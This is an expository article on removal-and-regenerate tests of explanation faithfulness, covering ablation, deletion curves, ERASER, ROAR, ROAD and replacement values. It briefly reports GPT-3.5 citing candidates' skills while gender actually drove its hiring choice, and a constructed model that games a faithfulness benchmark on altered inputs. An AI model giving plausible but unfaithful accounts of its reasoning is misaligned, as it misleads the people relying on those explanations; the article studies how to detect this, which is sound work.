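# Removal-and-regenerate tests of whether an explanation is faithful

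## What a removal test is and what it can show

A removal test checks an explanation of something an AI system did. The tester removes the cause that the explanation names, has the system produce its output again, and looks at what changed. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called this kind of reasoning the method of difference. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods of explaining machine-learning models that work by removing something.

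Suppose a hospital asks a language model which of two candidates, a man and a woman, is better qualified for a nursing job. The model picks the woman and gives her problem-solving skills as the reason. The hospital then swaps the two genders in the question, leaves everything else the same and asks again. If the skills decided the answer, the model should still pick the candidate who has them, who is now a man. If it picks the other candidate, gender influenced the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in *Walk the Talk?*. The model usually switched candidates and never mentioned gender.

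That result is easy to interpret, but many are not. Whether a change after removal shows a cause, and whether the lack of a change rules one out, depends on how the system works internally and exactly how the tester did the removal.

### Faithful, complete and sound explanations

The reason the model gave was plausible, meaning that most readers would accept it. But a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the output, whether or not it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind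 the judge could get.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighted words look more convincing, so users trust the right answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. People also can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

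The remaining option is to test the explanation with a check it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any such check, and notes that some explanation methods give the same output even after someone has randomized the model's weights, which means they aren't describing the model. Finding the relevant information inside the model isn't enough either, because a model can encode many things that it never uses in reaching a decision, as Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. A tester who finds the candidates' gender in the model's internal numbers learns that the model encoded it, but not whether the model used it to decide.

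*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation complete if it includes everything that influenced the output, and sound if everything it cites had an influence. The nurse explanation is incomplete because it leaves out gender. The gender swap can't show whether it is also unsound, because the skills may have mattered too. To find out, the tester would have to remove the skills from the question. In general, to test soundness, the tester removes what the explanation cites, and the output should change if the explanation is sound. To test completeness, the tester removes what the explanation leaves out, and the output should stay the same if the explanation is complete.

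The field's vocabulary is inconsistent. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers using one term for several quantities and several terms for one. "Completeness" is one example. In feature attribution, where a method gives each input feature a numerical share of the prediction, it means that the shares add up to the prediction minus some baseline (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). An attribution can meet this condition and still credit the wrong features.

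All of these properties come in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful one. A removal test should therefore ideally measure how much an explanation leaves out or gets wrong.

### The four steps

In counterfactual regeneration, the tester chooses a target, removes it, has the system regenerate its output, and compares the new output with the original. The test is counterfactual because it uses a case that did not occur, the same one without the target. The system produces its output again for that case, so the tester doesn't have to guess what it would have done.

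A removal test can target part of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a concept like a candidate's gender. It can also target a part inside the model, or a step in the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Another possible target is knowledge the model picked up in training. Researchers try to remove this by unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer has or shows that knowledge.

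A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer, using weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. The numbers computed for a particular input are called activations, and they change with the input. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and blocks that process each place separately. Heads and blocks all add their results to a running total. At the end, the network turns this total into logits, which are scores for each word or piece of a word that could come next. A higher logit means that the word is more likely.

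The second step, removal, always puts something in place of what was removed. Blacking out part of an image, for example, leaves a black patch there. In the nurse question, the swap replaced one gender with the other. Matton and colleagues also use edits that leave a reader unable to tell a concept's value, and the two kinds of edit may have different effects. Inside a network, removal is called ablation, which means overwriting a part so that it no longer carries its usual signal. The replacement value may be zero, an average, or the value the part takes on another input, and the result can depend heavily on the choice.

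Then comes regeneration. There are three ways to do it, and they answer different questions.

The removal test that takes the least compute reruns the model, with its weights unchanged, on the altered input or with the altered activation. This shows whether this trained model depends on the target in this case.

A single rerun proves little with a language model, because the model usually draws each next word at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. The tester therefore samples new text many times, with and without the target (Matton and colleagues asked the nurse question 100 times in each version). If the target is a step in the chain of thought, the tester deletes it and has the model write the rest itself, which is called resampling. This shows how the spread of answers shifts when the model has to continue without the step, though the model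 may write the same step again in other words.

The third way is to retrain. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blank out the supposedly important pixels in every image of a dataset and train new models on what is left. They call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It shows whether a model can learn the task without the missing information but, as they acknowledge, it tests a different model from the one whose explanation was in doubt.

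Rerunning and retraining can give opposite results without either being wrong. Suppose a model has learned to output *a* from data in which a second feature, *b*, is always an exact copy of *a*. If we set *a* to zero and rerun the model, its output falls to zero. If we instead delete *a* from the data and retrain, the new model learns to use *b* and performs just as well. The rerun shows that the original model used *a*, while retraining shows that a model can learn the task without it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction for feature attribution and, for most purposes, favors being true to the model. That seems right for checking an explanation of one model's output, since that model never used *b*.

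The last step is to compare:

effect = output with the part − output after removal

A positive effect means the part was pushing the output up. Signs vary between papers. Gat and colleagues subtract the other way round, while Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the rise in the model's error, so a harmful removal also gives a positive number. When the output is a choice between answers, the test compares how often each answer comes up. A matched control, which applies the same kind and amount of removal to something the explanation does not cite, also helps. If deleting any five words from a question changes the answer, a change after deleting the five cited words is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

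Luo and colleagues omit this final comparison because they aim to make the answer match the explanation. They remove from the question every concept that the model's explanation did not cite as an influence on the answer, ask the model again, and return its second answer.

### Four small systems

To judge how far to trust the measured effect, it helps to try the procedure on systems so small that we know the right answer in advance. Each system below has two parts, *a* and *b*, and an output *y*. Removing a part means setting it to zero unless another replacement value is given.

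If *y* = 3*a* + *b*, and *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 4. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output to 1, so the effect of *a* is 3. The effect of *b* is 1, and removing both lowers the output by 4, the sum of the two effects. People tend to have this case in mind when they run a removal test. Even here, the effect of *a* depends on what replaces it. Replacing *a* with its average measures its effect relative to its usual value rather than its absence. If that average is 0.5, the effect is 1.5. If *a* is 1 in every input the system receives, its average is also 1 and the effect is zero.

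Now let *y* = max(*a*, *b*), again with both at 1, so the output is 1. Removing either part leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there. Each part has an effect of 0, and anyone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But removing both drops the output to 0. This is called redundancy, which means that two or more parts each suffice for the output, so removing one changes little.

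The max system also shows why it is useful to distinguish necessary causes from sufficient ones. A part is necessary for an output if removing it destroys the output while everything else stays in place. It is sufficient if restoring it brings back the output while everything else is still missing. In the max system, each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. An ordinary removal test detects only necessity. To detect sufficiency, the tester has to start with both parts at zero and restore one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither property implies the other, and they contrast this OR-like system with an AND. With *y* = min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two, removing either part lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, twice the actual output. Restoring one part alone has no effect.

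Philosophers know this problem well. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of these tests to David Lewis, who in 1973 took one event to depend causally on another if it would occur with the other and would not occur without it. By that standard, neither *a* nor *b* in the max system is a cause of the output, which is absurd because something produced it. Lewis later said that this kind of dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. The obvious remedy is to remove parts in groups, but the number of groups to test grows quickly, and 20 parts already make more than a million.

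In the next system, *b* depends on *a*. Let *y* = *a* + *b*, with *b* = 1 − 0.7*a*. When *a* is 1, *b* is 0.3 and the output is 1.3. When the tester removes *a*, *b* rises to 1 and the output falls to 1. The measured loss is 0.3, although *a* was contributing 1. In compensation, or self-repair, other parts contribute more after a removal, so the loss is smaller than the removed part's contribution.

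The direct effect of *a* is what *a* adds to the output, which is 1. The tester can measure it by holding *b* at 0.3 during the removal. The total effect is the change in the output once later parts have responded, which is 0.3. The difference of 0.7 is the rise in *b*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures compensation in language models this way, by adding up the changes in the direct effects of later parts after an ablation. Measuring *b* also distinguishes compensation from redundancy, because *b* rises here after the removal but stays at 1 in the max system.

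Compensation can completely hide a part's effect. If *b* = 1 − *a*, the output is 1 whatever the value of *a*. Mueller retells a similar example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so the boulder's total effect on survival is zero, even though it was dangerous.

In this system, *b* compensates for *a* all the time, not only when *a* fails. The 0.7 applies at every value of *a*, so *b* is already 0.65 when *a* is 0.5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the same claim about real networks. Earlier studies had mostly found compensation by ablating part of a network and measuring what changed.

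In the last system, *y* = *b* if *a* lies between 4 and 6, and otherwise *y* = 0. In every case the system is given, *a* is close to 5, so it carries no information about the case, and all the differences between outputs come from *b*. Yet when *b* is 1, setting *a* to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, as large an effect as removing *b*. This result is misleading because setting *a* to zero puts the system into an off-distribution state, one unlike those that occur in training or normal use. Replacing *a* with its average, 5, or with its value from another case, say 4.9, has no effect on the output.

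Li and Janson call the damage from an ablation deletion when it removes information that the model was using, and spoofing when the replacement value gives the model false or incoherent information. In this system, the whole loss comes from spoofing. Their remedy is to replace the part with whichever constant does the least damage, which here could be any number from 4 to 6. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) raises the same concern about transformers, where all the parts read from and add to one running total, so zeroing a part that is irrelevant to the task can disrupt later parts that are relevant.

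The zero test correctly shows that the system needs *a* to be in range, much as a fire needs oxygen. This explains what keeps the system running, but it is a poor explanation of why this case got this output and another case got a different one, which is what an explanation of an output is usually for.

An average can also be a value that never occurs in the system. If *a* were near 2 in half of all cases and near 8 in the other half, its average would be 5. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this objection to both zeros and averages as the argument for using values from other real inputs.

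## Deleting input features, with and without retraining

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. In an image, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap over the picture. In text, the parts are words or pieces of words. The scores come from a separate procedure run on the model, not from an explanation the model generates.

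Many of these procedures start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Others need no access to the inside of the model. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) repeatedly cover random parts of an image and record the probability the network gives to a class each time. A pixel gets a high score if that probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. In one of their examples, a network gave some probability to "cow" for a photo of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

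Explanation methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of importance, 0 means no relation). Users therefore need a way to tell which scores to believe. The obvious test is to delete the high-scoring features and see how the output changes.

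### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers had often tested a heatmap by comparing it with a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may recognize a car by the road under it, in which case a heatmap that correctly highlights the road would score poorly.

The deletion test evaluates a heatmap without human judgment. The tester ranks the pixels by score, replaces the top few percent with gray, reruns the model and records the probability of the class it originally predicted. The tester then replaces a few percent more, and repeats this until the whole image is gray. The results are plotted as a curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the pixels with the highest scores are the ones the model depends on, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from an image with little or no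 detail and restores the pixels, highest score first. With a good heatmap, the probability rises quickly and the area under the curve is large. Roughly, deletion tests whether the high-scoring pixels are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

Removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacements for insertion and deletion. For insertion they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the classifier may label an oval patch of restored pixels a balloon, whatever the patch contains. For deletion they use a constant gray, because blurring a small region barely affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. They write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is an odd aim for a test of what the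 classifier normally uses.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the same idea into two numbers. ERASER is a collection of seven language datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. The explanation under test is a rationale, *r*, meaning a set of words picked out of the input *x*. If *m*(*x*)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class *j*, then:

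comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those words. It has low sufficiency, because the model stays confident when it gets only those words. (The second name is confusing, since a low number means that the words suffice. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) spells out the same directions.)

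Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to "positive" for the review "The film is great and I loved it", and the rationale is "great" and "loved". Without those two words the probability is 0.40, and with only those two words it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good. If the rationale cited only "great", deleting it might leave the probability at 0.93, because "loved" is still there, and comprehensiveness would drop to 0.02. A tester who had only that number couldn't tell whether the rationale was unsound, because "great" had no influence, or incomplete, because it left out a second word with the same effect. Sufficiency helps a little, since "great" on its own would still give a high probability and an irrelevant word would not.

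DeYoung and colleagues offered these as simple first metrics and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Other researchers have since adapted them to models that write text. One version keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its score, and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this can favor methods that give higher scores on average. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.3, the first keeps about eight words of a ten-word sentence and the second keeps about three. The first method can then look better at finding sufficient words simply because it keeps more of the sentence.

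Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals the same target. Both methods then keep the same expected number of words, and the tester can repeat the comparison at many targets. On Llama and Mistral models, no method was clearly better on the corrected sufficiency measure. Huang and Chan also run the test both with the model's attention free to change when words are missing and with it held at its original values. The two versions roughly correspond to measuring a total effect and a direct effect, so a score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which version produced it.

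### Why a drop is ambiguous

A photo with a third of its pixels grayed out, or a sentence with many words missing, doesn't look like anything in the training data. If the model's confidence falls, it may have lost information it was using, or the input may have become too unfamiliar. This is the off-distribution problem from the last of the four small systems, but it is easier to see here.

Deleting pixels without retraining can sharply reduce a network's accuracy even when the pixels are chosen at random. Hooker and colleagues took a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labeled photos. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A heatmap of random numbers would therefore have produced a steep curve of accuracy against pixels deleted.

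A tester should therefore at least compare against random deletion, but even then the replacement value can favor one explanation over another. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used the deletion test to score more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value. They also prove that this happens even when the model is just a weighted sum of its inputs. For example, suppose *y* = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, with *x*₁ = 6 and *x*₂ = 1. Setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so *x*₁ looks more important. If we instead add a random number between 0 and 1 to each input separately, the output changes by 0.5 on average for *x*₁ and by 1.5 for *x*₂, so *x*₂ looks more important.

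Insertion gave much steadier rankings across 11 fillers, but Picard and colleagues argue that this shouldn't reassure us. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the score comes from images that are still far off-distribution. The highest-scoring methods are those that get the model out of this state in the fewest steps. For most of the fillers they checked, the network confidently assigned a class to an image of pure filler, so the filler was not neutral. Across existing fillers, they found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the images natural. Testers who overwrite activations inside a network face the same trade-off.

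A model can also treat altered inputs differently from whole ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this with a detector that identifies altered texts and changes the model's predictions only for those. On one ERASER dataset of medical trial reports, comprehensiveness for *randomly chosen* rationales rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score (a measure of how well it classifies) stayed at 58.2. Ordinary models don't have such a detector, but the result shows that an explanation can score high on comprehensiveness even if it has nothing to do with how the model handles normal text.

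Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, point out that deleting words creates off-distribution inputs for models trained to predict the next word. Instead of deleting words, they generate fluent counterfactual texts that resemble what the model normally receives.

A fluent replacement removes one source of strangeness but adds information of its own. Replacing "great" with "dull" measures the difference between praise and criticism, while replacing it with "long" comes closer to measuring what happens without the praise. A tester might want either measurement, but the two effects will differ in size, so it makes sense to draw many replacements and look at the spread. For images, Picard and colleagues also tried filling the missing region with a generative model, but their trade-off remained.

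Researchers still use the curves. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) computes deletion and insertion in 100 steps, with the dataset's average color as filler. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. It does this with two kinds of filler because earlier work found the curves sensitive to such settings. Using two fillers is better than using one, though both can share a bias.

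*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises a different concern, that a network may give the same answer for a partly filled image as for the full one but compute it differently. The restored pixels are then enough to produce the answer, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model relied on them when it had the whole image. The paper optimizes the insertion score directly and then examines the computation inside the network that produced the score.

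### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues took another approach to the strangeness: train a model on images with gaps, so that gaps are normal for it. Their method, ROAR, works like this:

1. Train a network on the original images. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels with the average color. Make more copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
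3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Train five per dataset, because training has some randomness in it.
4. Compare the accuracy with what is left after removing the same share of pixels at random. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall faster.

They did this for 18 attribution methods on three image collections (ImageNet, one of food and one of birds). They also ran a reverse version that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. The two versions together required 540 altered datasets and, with five networks trained on each, about 2,700 training runs.

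Removing pixels at random reduced accuracy surprisingly little. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, a retrained network still classified 63.53% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.68% with nothing removed. Neighboring pixels in a photo tend to be similar, so a random tenth of them can carry most of the information.

Three common attribution methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random removal, and often did worse. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture and doesn't depend on the model. All three had seemed to work in the test without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random removal.

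This experiment and the methods it tested are old, but it is still worth covering because many later evaluations copied its design and the argument behind it is easy to get wrong.

### What retraining can and can't show

Hooker and colleagues make a good case for retraining. They argue that a model treats a gray pixel as missing information only if it has learned to. Without retraining, a tester can't tell how much of the harm comes from the gray and how much from losing the original pixel. Retraining on images with the same kind of gaps as the test images largely removes this distribution shift.

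When pixels were removed at random, the original network lost 76 points of accuracy and the retrained one lost 13. Most of that 63-point difference was probably an artifact of the gray pixels, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Part of the difference could come from pixels that the original network did use and that the retrained network found a substitute for.

The duplicate features from the previous section, where *b* is an exact copy of *a*, illustrate this. Suppose that the label equals *a*, which is 0 or 1 equally often, that a third feature *c* is irrelevant, and that the original model uses only *a*. The table gives the accuracy after removing the features that each of four explanations cites.

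| Explanation cites | Original model, rerun | New model, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50% | 100% |
| *b* | 100% | 100% |
| *c* | 100% | 100% |
| *a* and *b* | 50% | 50% |

The faithful explanation cites only *a*. Under ROAR, it scores the same as the explanation that cites the irrelevant *c*, and worse than the one that wrongly adds *b*. Rerunning the model without retraining does identify *a*, but it doesn't penalize the extra *b*, because removing two features together can't show that both mattered. The tester has to remove *b* alone to find out whether it mattered.

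In 2019, a reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues asked about a realistic version of this. Each image in the decoy MNIST dataset shows a handwritten digit and, in the corner, a decoy that indicates which digit it is. If a network uses only the corner, a heatmap that highlights the corner is right and shows readers a serious fault in the network. But once the corner is blank, a new network can learn to recognize the digit itself, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap gets a bad ROAR score.

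Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can hide a good explanation, but they argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This reasoning holds for the removed pixels as a group, because if no network can match the original's accuracy using what remains, the original must have used something in the removed region. The argument depends on retraining finding whatever information is left, and it doesn't show which of the removed pixels mattered. If accuracy doesn't fall, we can't conclude anything about the original model.

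Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each case has 16 features, and the label depends on a hidden number *z* that only four of them carry. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They take this as clear support for ROAR.

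Their formula allows another reading. It adds the same random noise to all 16 features in different proportions, about ten times as strong as the signal, and the 12 "useless" features contain almost nothing else. A model can use them to work out the noise and subtract it. In a two-feature version, with *p* = *z* + *n* and *q* = *n*, the model can compute *p* − *q* and get *z* exactly. *q* alone reveals nothing about *z*, but setting it to zero ruins the answer because the model was subtracting it. With 16 features, a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative ones, so it loses nothing. On this reading, the test without retraining correctly showed that the original model used the 12 features, and ROAR correctly showed that a model can be trained to do as well without them.

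The two kinds of test also give different results in practice. *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models* (Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a feature ranking for models made of many decision trees, designed around a test that adds noise to the top features and reruns the model without retraining. The ranking beat SHAP, a popular attribution method, on that test, but SHAP did better on remove-and-retrain.

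### Recursive ROAR

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) aimed to fix the redundancy problem. Their example is a movie review like the one above, containing both "great" and "liked". If an attribution method scores "great" highest, ROAR masks that word, but the retrained model gets the sentiment from "liked" and accuracy doesn't change.

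In Recursive ROAR, the tester masks the top 10% of words and retrains as before. The same attribution method then rescores the remaining words on the *retrained* model. If the method works, it should now give "liked" a high score, and the tester masks that word in the next round. With the duplicate features, the first round removes *a* and the second removes *b*. Accuracy then drops to 50%, which correctly counts in the method's favor.

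As a check, Madsen and colleagues reused the artificial data with 16 features, taking the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as removing the four informative features first, the best possible order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. They then tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of model. No method was consistently best, and each one's faithfulness depended on the task and the model. Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computation. On a dataset of long medical records about diabetes, only Recursive ROAR showed that the gradient was faithful.

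A drawback of Recursive ROAR is that, after the first round, every score describes a newly trained model. The score for *b* correctly explains the second model, even though the original model never used *b*. Recursive ROAR therefore evaluates an attribution method over a series of models, which is useful for choosing a method but doesn't check any single explanation of the original model.

A flat curve is also hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues treat a method as not faithful if it fails to beat random masking. But they note that some redundancy can survive unless the tester removes one word at a time, which takes far too much retraining for long texts. When they removed single words, their conclusions held even though the numbers changed.

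### When the gap gives away the answer

Retraining can also mislead when no features are redundant, because the position of the removed pixels can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the tester grays out a patch on the left in some images and on the right in others. A retrained network can then solve the task perfectly by checking which side the gray patch is on. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the heatmap looks worthless even though it correctly highlighted the object.

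The example comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), in which Rong, Leemann and colleagues also measured how much this matters on real images. They trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, using only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution method had marked. For one method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos.

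They split what the retrained network can learn into parts:

class information in the filled image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − mask information that the filled image hides

A tester wants to measure only the first part. If a single color marks every missing pixel, the network can infer the mask from the image, so the last part is zero and all the mask's information leaks into the result. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a small network could distinguish filled pixels from original ones almost without error.

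Their solution, ROAD (for "remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbors are missing too, the tester solves for all the missing pixels together. The tester also adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognizing the averages.

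With a flat color, the rankings of eight attribution methods depended heavily on whether the tester removed the most or least important pixels first. The rankings under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01, which is essentially no agreement. With ROAD's filler and retraining, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filler also made retraining mostly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the order of removal, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the flat color. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

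ROAD skips retraining, which saves computation and, more importantly here, means the test runs on the original model. It also avoids the strangest inputs. However, it can't fully remove information, since a pixel's neighbors often reveal roughly what the pixel was. It also works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, because it depends on neighboring pixels being similar, and neighboring words can't be averaged the way pixels can.

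### Blurry heatmaps score better

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo give the strongest evidence against ranking methods by ROAR. They blurred finished heatmaps without using the model or the image again. Blurring can't add information about the model, so it shouldn't make an explanation more faithful. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second kind of smoothing improved it in 74. The same two changes improved the ROAD score in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

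Accuracy after retraining seems to depend on the shape of what the tester removes. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each image in a collection of bird photos, without using the model to choose the pixels. A retrained network had 62% accuracy when they removed scattered random pixels, but 5.3% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Scattered removal leaves pixels spread over the whole photo, while a rectangle of that size can remove the whole bird. Across the attribution methods they tested, the roughness of the heatmaps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR (remove and retrain) accuracy.

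They also prove that a better ROAR score can go with a worse explanation. In one example, the label equals the first of two random bits. Some models rely on the first bit and others on the second, and a faithful attribution selects whichever bit the model uses. When it selects the second, the ROAR score is poor because a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. A rule that always selects the first bit gets the best possible score, since removing that bit reduces retrained accuracy to chance, even though the rule does not depend on the model being explained.

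This casts doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed pixels scattered across the image, and a reviewer of their paper warned that ROAR might favor coarse heatmaps. The paper's random baseline removed scattered pixels, so a method could beat it just by removing pixels in clumps. Nobody has established how much of the two methods' advantage came from clumping.

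Song and colleagues suggest keeping ROAR but reporting the roughness of the heatmaps next to the scores, so that readers can see when a method scores better only because of the shape of its heatmaps. It would also help to add a control that removes random regions as clumped as those the method removes. An easy way to get such regions is to use the same method's heatmap for a different image.

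## Removing parts of a network and choosing what replaces them

Deleting input features can show which words or pixels a model depends on, but not how the model uses them. To study how, researchers remove parts of the network itself. They still have to replace what they remove, and a bad replacement is harder to notice inside a network than in an input. A gray patch in a photo of a sheep is obviously out of place, but people can't tell by looking whether a list of several hundred activations is unusual.

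### Ablating a head, a neuron or a layer

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. To ablate an attention head, the tester lets the forward pass run normally up to that head, then overwrites the numbers the head was about to add to the running total. The pass then continues, with every later layer working from the altered total. The earlier layers and all the weights stay the same.

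A neuron is a single number inside one of the blocks that process each position in the text separately. To ablate it, the tester overwrites that number before the block uses it to compute what to add to the running total. To ablate a whole layer, the tester overwrites everything the layer adds. If the replacement is zero, the running total passes through unchanged, as if the layer weren't there.

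The tester can also ablate a part at every position in the text or only at some. Another option is to cut a single connection, so that one later head receives the replacement value while everything else receives the original. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

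### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Much of the research on replacement values uses one small task. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, gets a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then breaks off as John gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

Zero ablation removes everything a part adds, including what it adds on every input. If a head always outputs roughly the same numbers, later layers have adapted to them during training, and setting them to zero can put the network in a state far from any normal one. Adding random noise to the input, another common method, can do the same.

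Mean ablation replaces a part's value with its average over a set of inputs. This removes the information that varies within the set and keeps what is constant. If the set consists of sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average can still carry the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Mean ablation usually leaves the network closer to its normal state than replacing the value with zeros does, although the average may be a value the part never takes.

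Resample ablation replaces a part's value with the value that part takes on another input. (In causal scrubbing, a full hypothesis about the network determines which inputs may supply the value.) The new value is normal, but its combination with the rest of the network's state may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

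Resampling also brings in information about the other input. Miller and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on naming which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all its parts with averages (mean ablation), it was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because the replacement values gave it a wrong answer.

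Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method, replaces the removed part with whichever constant harms task performance least. There is no formula for this constant, so testers have to search for it. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inside of networks, the search starts at the mean and adjusts the value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples stops improving.

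Replacements that remove the same information about the input can produce very different measured damage. Suppose that the output equals *a*, which is 4 or 6 equally often, and that we measure damage as the squared error. Replacing *a* with its mean, 5, which is the optimal constant here, always gives an error of 1. Resampling *a* gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so 2 on average. Replacing it with zero gives 16 or 36, so 26 on average.

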